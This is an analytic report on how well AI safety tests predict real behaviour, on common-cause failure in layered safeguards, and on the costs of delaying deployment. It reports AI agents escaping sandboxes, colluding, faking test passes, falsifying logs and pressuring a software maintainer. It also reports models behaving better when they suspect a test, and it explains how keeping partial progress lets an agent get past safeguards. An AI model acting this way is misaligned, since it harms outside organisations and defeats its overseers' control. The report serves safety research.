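### What Anthropic's sandbox figures can mean

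Anthropic also tested whether its models would stay within a deliberately weakened sandbox, counting the scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and the earlier Mythos 5 in 39 per cent, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

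The difference of 0.2 percentage points between the two newer models is too small to matter. Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios per model to be confident that it was not due to chance. The fall from 39 per cent is far larger and almost certainly reflects a real change in how the models behave in this test, but it is less clear whether their behaviour in real use has changed similarly.

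Let s be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, g its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and h its rate in the other runs. The overall rate is then

s × g + (1 − s) × h.

An imaginary model might suspect a test in 96 per cent of test runs but only 5 per cent of real tasks. If it misbehaved 1 per cent of the time when it suspected a test and 50 per cent of the time otherwise, it would misbehave in about 3 per cent of test runs and about 48 per cent of real tasks. Another model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time whatever it suspected would get about the same test result, although it would be far less dangerous in real use.

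The test result cannot rule out that Mythos 5.2 resembles the more dangerous model. Nobody has shown that it does, and a gap that large would probably show up quickly in use. But Anthropic says that because the model often suspects it is being tested, its behaviour in the real world is harder to predict.

After AISI's security incident of July 2026, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in simulations of the same events. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested.

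Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. A model that breaks the rules when it suspects a test has still broken them, and its suspicion may be wrong. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore advises evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. The 39 per cent for Mythos 5 is thus stronger evidence of a problem than the 3.1 per cent for its successor is evidence that the problem has been solved.

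### Does awareness make models behave better?

In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, although a model that notices a test might be expected to behave better.

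Telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but they did much better when the researchers told them its correct purpose and much worse when the researchers told them a wrong one. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A model might, for example, ignore a warning because it mistakes the exercise for a test of persistence.

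A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with a flaw in its scoring.

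The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They may fit OpenAI's results better than they seem to, since the added line stated both that this was a test and what it was measuring. If so, the most important factor is whether a model knows which behaviour the testers want to see. Test results could then be better or worse than the model's usual behaviour, and the testers might not know which.

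### More realistic tests

One remedy is to make tests so realistic that models cannot tell them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues do this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by taking a sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and cutting each one off just before a reply. The new model then writes the reply, and another AI system checks it for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

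This makes the tests much harder to recognise. Given complete records, a detector based on GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones.

The forecasts were informative but rough, generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates for GPT-5.4 and two earlier models. The worst error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real software, which engineers can probably fix. Overall, forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue,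 because many rates had hardly changed. They did better where a rate had changed by at least half, which is where a forecast is most useful.

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they act on outside systems. A developer cannot easily rebuild every file and service that an agent might use, and letting an untested agent act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI system imitate the responses of those services. When that system had access to the original records and a copy of the code, a detector asked to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

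Outsiders face a bigger problem because they rarely have recent private conversations to work from. Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. It predicted ordinary failures surprisingly well, but its errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely connected with agents, which are also the ones that matter most for loss of control.

AISI has built realistic tests for agents too. According to miclchen, the tests simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models could not reliably distinguish this setting from AISI's own everyday use of such an agent. But when researchers asked them to, models could still tell tasks designed to test alignment from ordinary ones.

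This difficulty may be permanent for the most serious risks. The grid agent can cause a blackout only if somebody gives it authority over a real grid, and no responsible tester would do that before knowing it was safe. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that even checking whether a test is realistic requires data from real deployment, so better tests can't entirely remove the need to generalise from safe situations to dangerous ones.

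Developers could also make tests harder to recognise by removing descriptions of them from the models' training text. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) argues that this is feasible and would be somewhat useful, but the argument rests mostly on intuition, and the experiments are still under way.

### Looking inside the model

If a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers can try to suppress that recognition. They look for a pattern of internal activity that accompanies it, weaken that pattern, and run the test again. If the model then behaves worse, recognition was probably making it look better than it was.

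Anthropic has done this with several models. When researchers weakened patterns associated with fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more (Hobbhahn, 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). Suppressing one such pattern in a later Claude model moderately increased misbehaviour, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. The rate rose above that of Claude Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5.

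These experiments are the most direct evidence that a model can look better behaved than it is when it recognises a test, and they show roughly how much. A moderate increase in misbehaviour without that recognition is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that recognition was not masking far worse behaviour in those models. The method would be even more useful for Mythos 5.2, where it could show whether the 3.1 per cent rate holds when the model no longer recognises the test.

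The method's main weakness is that researchers can suppress only the patterns they have found, and a model might represent the same suspicion in several ways. For now, the method is therefore better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Weakening a pattern could also impair something else the model needs to behave well. Researchers also need access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack.

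### Learning from a limited release

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before allowing wider use of its agents inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use. Because of this, Verma and Tkeshelashvili, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, would rely more on releasing a model in stages, watching how it behaves and renewing its authorisation regularly, though they still consider tests before release necessary.

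Real use partly solves the problem of representativeness, because the agent is doing its actual job. But each stage represents the next only if the job stays the same, and the 3/n rule still limits how quickly a company can expand. After 100,000 tasks without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in 100,000. If the next stage has a million tasks, the company should be prepared for as many as 30 failures. That is acceptable if each failure cuts power to one street for an hour, but not if the first could black out a region.

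The company must also notice the failures. If its monitors catch only a share d of them, n tasks without an alert show that the rate is below

3/(d × n),

so a monitor that misses nine failures in ten makes the evidence ten times weaker. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored its internal coding agents. As miclchen recounts, the company had examined tens of millions of records over five months and found no real case at the highest level of severity, which it reserved for coherent scheming. With 30 million records and a perfect monitor, the rate would be below one in 10 million. But OpenAI said it could not confidently estimate how many cases the monitor missed, and scheming is the behaviour that a model would try hardest to conceal.

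Four months later, OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face. The attack involved newer models in a different setting, so it does not prove that the monitor had missed anything. But it shows that a clean record for one group of agents may be weak evidence of how the next group will behave.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

The 3/n rule counts each trial only as a pass or a fail, which discards information about how likely the model was to fail. A model may answer two prompts safely even though it had a one in 100 chance of answering the first badly and a one in a billion chance of answering the second badly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures that testers have not yet seen.

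They calculate how likely each test prompt is to produce a given bad output. For a fixed piece of text, this doesn't require billions of attempts, because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next. They then look at the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad output from the riskiest of n prompts. As n grows, Q(n) tends to follow the pattern

−ln Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ,

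where the researchers estimate C and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one in a billion chance of getting a bad answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The number of zeros has fallen by a third, from nine to six. If it falls by a third again with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in 10,000 chance, and the riskiest of a million about one in 60. The test would almost certainly have produced no bad answers, but the developer would know to expect them soon after release.

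Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other things. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts of the riskiest prompt underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Across all their experiments, they could forecast risk for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

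This is useful because it could turn a test of a million prompts into a forecast for a billion. But it assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same mix, so it doesn't address evaluation awareness or ice storms missing from the tests. It also works only if the danger builds up gradually across prompts. It would probably have missed the strange tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3, because no one could have predicted from ordinary prompts what a few odd strings would do. Similarly, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

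### What result would settle the point?

The dispute can be tested in a fairly straightforward way when failures are common enough to count. Before each release, a developer would publish the rates at which it expected its agents to exceed their authority, hide their actions or disable a safeguard, with a range for each figure. Independent evaluators would then measure the rates in real use. If the forecasts proved accurate over several generations of models, including models that usually suspect they are being tested, the defenders of testing would have a strong case. If they are right, suppressing a model's recognition of tests should also make little difference to its results. If a model passed realistic tests and then misbehaved at many times the predicted rate, the doubters would be right, at least about the methods in use. Williams and colleagues have begun this work with chatbots,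 but nobody has yet done it for agents with serious authority.

No such count could show that the risk is low enough when even one disaster would be unacceptable. The sample safety case for the grid agent set a limit of one in 100,000 on the yearly chance of a long regional blackout. Showing by direct testing that the agent meets this limit would take 300,000 agent-years without a blackout.

The company could instead test the steps that lead to one. About 300 simulated years without a dangerous command would show that the agent issues one in less than 1 per cent of years. Another 300 drills could show that the safety device fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and 30 more could show that the operators' attempts to recover fail less than 10 per cent of the time. Multiplied together, these limits come to one in 100,000, and a utility could run this many tests. But the multiplication is valid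 only if the agent's mistakes, the device's faults and the operators' errors are independent.

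## Do layered safeguards fail together?

The one-in-100,000 figure for the grid agent holds only if its three steps fail for unrelated reasons. The case for containment, the third response, also depends heavily on this condition, because it relies on several imperfect safeguards together making a very good one.

### How much a small shared cause matters

Suppose the grid company surrounds its agent with four safeguards, and each misses 10 per cent of dangerous faults. If they fail independently, one fault in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose 5 per cent of each safeguard's misses come from a single cause that defeats all four at once, such as a power cut in the room where they run. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each safeguard still misses 10 per cent of faults, so testing them one at a time would give the same results. Yet the shared cause alone lets through 5 per cent of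 10 per cent, or one fault in 200, which is about fifty times as many as before.

More generally, if n safeguards each miss a share p of faults, and a share β of those misses has a common cause, the share of faults that gets past them all is roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Adding safeguards shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

| Safeguards | Faults that get through, per million, if failures are independent | The same, if 5% of misses share a cause |
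|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 10,000 | about 14,100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 5,900 |
| 4 | 100 | about 5,080 |
| 5 | 10 | about 5,010 |

Four safeguards that share a cause of failure are still about twenty times better than one. But adding a fifth safeguard of the same kind would stop only about 70 more faults per million. Halving β would stop about 2,500 more, and adding a fifth safeguard that the shared cause did not affect would stop about 4,600 more. A company with money for one improvement should therefore usually spend it on making its safeguards less alike.

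The same problem affects the grid agent's safety case. Suppose that, once every 2,000 years on average, a single cyberattack made the agent issue a dangerous command, disabled the safety device and locked out the operators. The yearly chance of a long blackout would then be about fifty times the limit, even if every separate test result were correct.

### Fukushima and "normal accidents"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan off from the electricity grid. Its emergency diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later a tsunami much higher than the designers had allowed for flooded the site. It left only one of the station's 13 generators usable, and three reactors melted down. Two of the unusable generators stood above the water, but the flood had ruined the electrical equipment that connected them to their reactors.

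The thirteen generators gave less protection than it might seem, because most of them depended on the same estimate of how high a wave could be. It had influenced where the designers put the generators and the equipment that connected them. The common cause was therefore partly a mistaken belief, which would not appear on any diagram of the plant.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows so quickly from the last that people have no time to intervene. Perrow also warned that extra safeguards add complexity. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked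 the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied by studying organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These "high-reliability organisations" train constantly and reward people for reporting mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop flight operations. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that he mostly sided with Perrow, although there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion.

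Perrow's claim is hard to refute unless it specifies how often accidents should happen, because a system that has had no accident may simply not have had one yet. The Berkeley research shows that organisations can make accidents much rarer. But an aircraft carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months, so it is unclear how much of this success an AI company could copy.

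### What AI safeguards have in common

For many AI companies, the first safeguard is training the model to behave well, often with a combination of methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether such methods would fail in the same circumstances, comparing seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail. These conditions include a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, AI systems that collude, and a sudden jump in capability.

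Three of the methods are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models: having people rate the model's outputs, having an AI system rate them, and "weak-to-strong" training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai judged the first vulnerable to five of the seven conditions, and the other two vulnerable to the same five plus collusion. A company that used all three might therefore have little more protection than if it used only one.

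Other combinations looked better. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the internal patterns that go with concepts such as honesty. According to the paper's table, the only weakness these two clearly share is that a model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. An AI system built to explain and predict but not to act would avoid most of the weaknesses, but it would probably be less capable, which gives companies a commercial reason to choose the methods that are most likely to fail together.

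Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it can't be used to estimate β. It counts a method as vulnerable if the method has a non-negligible chance of failing under some condition. If two methods each fail independently one time in ten under that condition, both will fail only one time in a hundred. The paper also leaves out monitoring and other outside controls, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers because they work differently than the methods it covers.

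But monitors can fail for the same reason too. Many are AI models, and a monitor from the same family as the agent may have the same blind spots. Several monitors may read the same logs, and all of them become less reliable if the agent can falsify those logs or keep its reasoning out of them. Different safeguards may also depend on the same people. If one team sets the limits, designs the tests and answers the alarms, a tight deadline may make it careless about all three.

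A capable agent that looks for gaps makes the problem worse. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of getting past each of four independent safeguards. If the agent has to pass all four in a single attempt, it will need 10,000 attempts on average. If it can stay past one safeguard while it works on the next, it will need an average of ten attempts for each, or 40 altogether. So even safeguards that fail independently give far less protection when an agent can keep its partial progress. To prevent this, operators have to notice a partial success and undo it.

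### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's models did something like this in July 2026. The company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws, and ran each agent in its own sandbox. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products, because these would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents began communicating without permission, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

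METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. According to OpenAI, the check they were trying to defeat was not in its version of the scorer.

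OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident makes clear:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an internal service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.

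By 8 July the agents were communicating and using the internet again. The repairs had erased their messages but not what the research model had learned. That model was being trained while agents used the earlier message board, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's investigation began with an alert on 19 July, eleven days after the agents were back online.

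So training failed to make the agents respect their limits, isolation failed to confine them, and staff failed to act on the early warnings. Monitoring of the research model's behaviour was not running. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports Pachocki's explanation that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same mistake probably explains why the isolation was too weak, and perhaps why staff let the test continue in June. If so, one mistaken belief weakened several safeguards, much as the estimate of wave height did at Fukushima. The sandboxes, though separate from each other, were also physically linked because they relied on the same internal service.

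The damage was limited. The agents copied some internal data and four private code repositories from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The company locked away the research model's weights and slowed other training. High-risk research now runs behind two separate layers of network isolation, so that a fault in one should leave the other working. When another agent reached the internet in September, monitors noticed within minutes instead of days.

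OpenAI also says that its newer monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight, and an alert helps only if people respond to it. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and didn't stop it.

The logs may also be unreliable. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to falsify the agents' records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation therefore had some of the same weaknesses as the monitoring.

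### AISI's test and Anthropic's four incidents

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI found a similar problem in its own testing. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs.

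AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. It had no dedicated monitor for the runs, and the activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. A general security alert then exposed it, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The maintainer had refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

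AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, because errors in some prompts had made the exercise seem impossible to complete without breaking the rules.

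In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. By then, Järviniemi and colleagues had replayed the events in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. If models from different companies make the same excuses, they may also accept them, so using another company's model as the monitor, a common remedy for shared blind spots, may be less effective. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this general kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI had found that the model never went beyond its authorised target in one of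 its own tests. The tests were different, so both results may be right, but a company that relied only on its own test would have judged the model too favourably.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a clearer common cause. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

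| Safeguard | Hugging Face attack | AISI's test | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Failed | Failed in 10 of 122 runs | Failed, though the instructions wrongly described a simulation |
| The developer's cyber filters | Off | Off | Off |
| Isolation from the internet | Failed | Lifted on purpose | Missing by mistake |
| Monitoring during the run | Not running on the main model | General security monitoring only | None in real time |
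| What exposed the activity | Hugging Face's own defences, then an alert at OpenAI | A general security alert | Anthropic's later searches |

In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found that all the cases known by early August involved disabled filters, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet. AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such tests. So three organisations had similar accidents in the same year partly because they followed the same practice.

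### How far do the incidents apply to normal use?

These conditions were unusual, because a customer's agent normally runs with the filters on and few customers set hundreds of impossible tasks. When OpenAI later repeated its test with the instructions and software of a public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The nine runs out of 43 are therefore a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this for an ordinary customer.

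The behaviour also appeared outside tests of hacking. On 8 May, according to OpenAI, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet that referred to documents it could not open. Nobody had meant the task to be impossible, but the agent tried, and failed, to get round its network restrictions to finish it. Broken links and missing files are common in office work, so customers' agents will often meet the same kind of obstacle, though with more safeguards around them.

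The incidents are also direct evidence about one kind of real use, a developer's work with its own unreleased models. It is reasonable to weaken filters to measure what a model can do, as defenders of these tests usually argue, but the other safeguards should then be strengthened first. Under the nuclear safety rule that no level of defence may be missing, OpenAI and AISI should have had monitoring in place before they switched off the filters.

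### Did containment fail?

Jackson and Ford (2026) conclude in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that everyone responsible for advanced AI, including the companies, is unprepared. Axios (2026) reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls it a major warning shot that may be the last.

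A more hopeful reading is that the inner safeguards failed but outer ones caught the problem before it caused lasting harm. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the immediate consequences at Hugging Face were limited, though they could have been much worse in a hospital or power grid. Both July incidents seem to be deviations on the Playbook's scale, far short of bounded loss of control.

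Containment failed in both cases, because the agents affected people and systems outside the tests, though the damage was limited. The outer safeguards deserve some credit for that, but it is hard to say how much. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, but they don't know why so many ended then. Something other than detection may have stopped most of the agents. The agents were also only trying to pass a test. A system trying to keep its access might have been much harder to remove, and no safeguard had ensured that these agents' aim was so limited.

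Still, the people who did catch something were mostly outsiders. Hugging Face's security team didn't know OpenAI's model existed, so the team hadn't underestimated it, and the software maintainer had no stake in AISI's exercise. Their safeguards were independent, as the arithmetic requires. This supports layered defence, but an operator such as the grid company can't base its safety case on the chance that an outsider will probably notice a problem.

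### Testing whether safeguards are independent

A company can at least measure how often its own safeguards fail together. Suppose it plants 1,000 dangerous faults in a copy of the control system. If four safeguards each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, one fault in 10,000 will get past all four, so there is only about a 10 per cent chance that any of the 1,000 will. If 5 per cent of each safeguard's misses come from a cause shared by all four, about five faults should get through, and the chance of seeing at least one is over 99 per cent. The test is therefore a fairly cheap way to discover that a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 is badly wrong.

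The test works only if the planted faults include the ones that trigger the shared cause. Drills in dry weather would not have shown that a flood could disable Fukushima's generators. The company therefore also needs to list what each safeguard depends on, including its power supply, software, staff and assumptions about the agent, and look for anything that more than one safeguard relies on. It could, for example, give the device that limits sudden shifts in supply its own power and no network connection, and let the night operator disconnect the agent without asking the manager who bought it.

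The drills should also let testers keep their progress from one attempt to the next. If testers have to start over each time, they will measure the protection against an agent that needs 10,000 attempts, when a real one may need only 40.

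## What does waiting cost, and will others wait?

A company that finds a shared weakness in its safeguards can keep its agent switched off until engineers fix the weakness. But the company loses something by waiting, and the delay may achieve little if competitors release their own systems in the meantime. How much a company or country would lose by waiting, and whether others would wait too, largely determine which of the three responses is practical for it.

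### A simple model of delay

Suppose a country is deciding when to let its utilities give AI agents authority over the grid. If it does so today, there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. Safety research lowers this risk over time, but each year of waiting costs $500 million in lost savings. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which it falls, L the loss from a disaster and c the yearly cost of waiting. If the country waits t years, the risk at release is

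p(t) = p × e⁻ʳᵗ,

and the total expected cost is

c × t + p(t) × L.

At any moment, waiting longer costs c a year and lowers the expected loss by r × p(t) × L a year. The country should therefore wait until

r × p(t) × L = c.

If r is 0.3, the risk falls by about a quarter every year. At first, waiting reduces the expected loss by $1.5 billion a year, three times what it costs. The best wait is about 3.7 years, which lowers the risk at release to about 1.7 per cent. The total expected cost is then about $3.5 billion, compared with $5 billion for releasing the agents immediately.

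| r | Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 5% |
| 0.1 | about 10% | none | 5% |
| 0.3 | about 26% | 3.7 years | 1.7% |
| 1 | about 63% | 2.3 years | 0.5% |
| 3 | about 95% | 1.1 years | 0.2% |

Moderate progress in safety research justifies the longest wait. When research is slow, waiting adds too little safety to be worth the delay, and when it is fast, the country doesn't need to wait long.

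If the risk doesn't fall, waiting only postpones the same risk, so the country should release the agents now or never. The expected loss of $5 billion equals ten years of savings, so releasing the agents is worthwhile only if the country expects them to be useful for more than ten years.

The best waiting time grows slowly with the size of the disaster, L. Multiplying L by 1,000 adds about 23 years, but if L is infinite, no wait is long enough.

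### Adding a rival

Now suppose that each year of waiting also brings a 1 per cent chance that a rival causes a disaster of the same size, and that releasing the agents would remove this danger. The yearly cost of waiting rises by $1 billion to $1.5 billion, which equals what waiting is worth at the start, so there is no longer a case for waiting.

A release probably wouldn't remove the danger, though. If a foreign developer is about to release a faulty system, releasing a better one at home doesn't stop it. The better system might help defenders repair weaknesses in time. Its owner might even use it to keep others from building a rival system, but then everyone else would depend on the owner's good intentions. If releasing the agents removes only a fifth of the danger, the best wait is still about 2.5 years. An early release could also add to the danger by making rivals hurry.

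If a country considers a disaster worse than any financial loss, the savings it loses by waiting don't affect its decision. But if it has a rival, it must also consider the disaster the rival might cause, so it should aim to make a disaster from either source as unlikely as possible. If releasing the agents really did remove a 1 per cent yearly danger, the country should release them after about 16 months. Even people who would accept any financial loss to avoid extinction therefore need to know how a release would change the danger from rivals.

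### The human cost of delay

Delaying a grid agent mostly costs money, but if a superintelligence is delayed, people might die whom it could have saved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served people well might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. Bostrom thinks building one is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison Yampolskiy and others have made.

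He starts by comparing an immediate launch with no launch at all. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about another 1,400. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

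Waiting for a lower risk can still be better than accepting a 97 per cent risk. In Bostrom's model, the average person has about a one in 40 chance of dying during each year of delay. If the risk from launching is 20 per cent, waiting another year is worthwhile when research would lower that risk by more than about two percentage points. On most of his assumptions, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longer if the risk starts very high and falls slowly. If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch.

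Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help them. Under many of the assumptions he models, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best launch date depends on the results, and it is later if the system keeps failing.

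The most important assumption is that only people already alive matter. If future generations count too, extinction is vastly worse and a few years' delay matters relatively little. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He also replied to a critic that governments usually take an even narrower view and care little about people in other countries. That is probably true, but how governments behave doesn't justify deciding about human extinction the same way.

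The acceptable risk, compared with never launching, also depends on the figure of 1,400 years. It would fall from 97 to 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life. Bostrom acknowledges that people could reasonably wait much longer if doctors found effective treatments for ageing without superintelligence. Such treatments might come from weaker AI systems that have no authority over anything dangerous. His argument is therefore a better reason to use AI for medical research than to hurry all AI into use.

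In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. An earlier essay, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, accepts that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but warns that it is rational for people who mainly value their own survival to take bigger risks. A company leader thinking about his own lifespan might therefore launch AGI earlier than humanity as a whole should want.

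Bostrom's plan also depends on containing a finished superintelligence while researchers study it during the pause. Their safeguards would have to hold against a system more capable than any they had contained before. If the safeguards failed, a pause before deployment would have come too late. Bostrom also leaves open whether anyone could carry out a pause well, and lists many ways it might backfire. For example, it might come too early and discredit later warnings, or drive the work into secret or military programmes.

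### Why companies hurry

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer, and that a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

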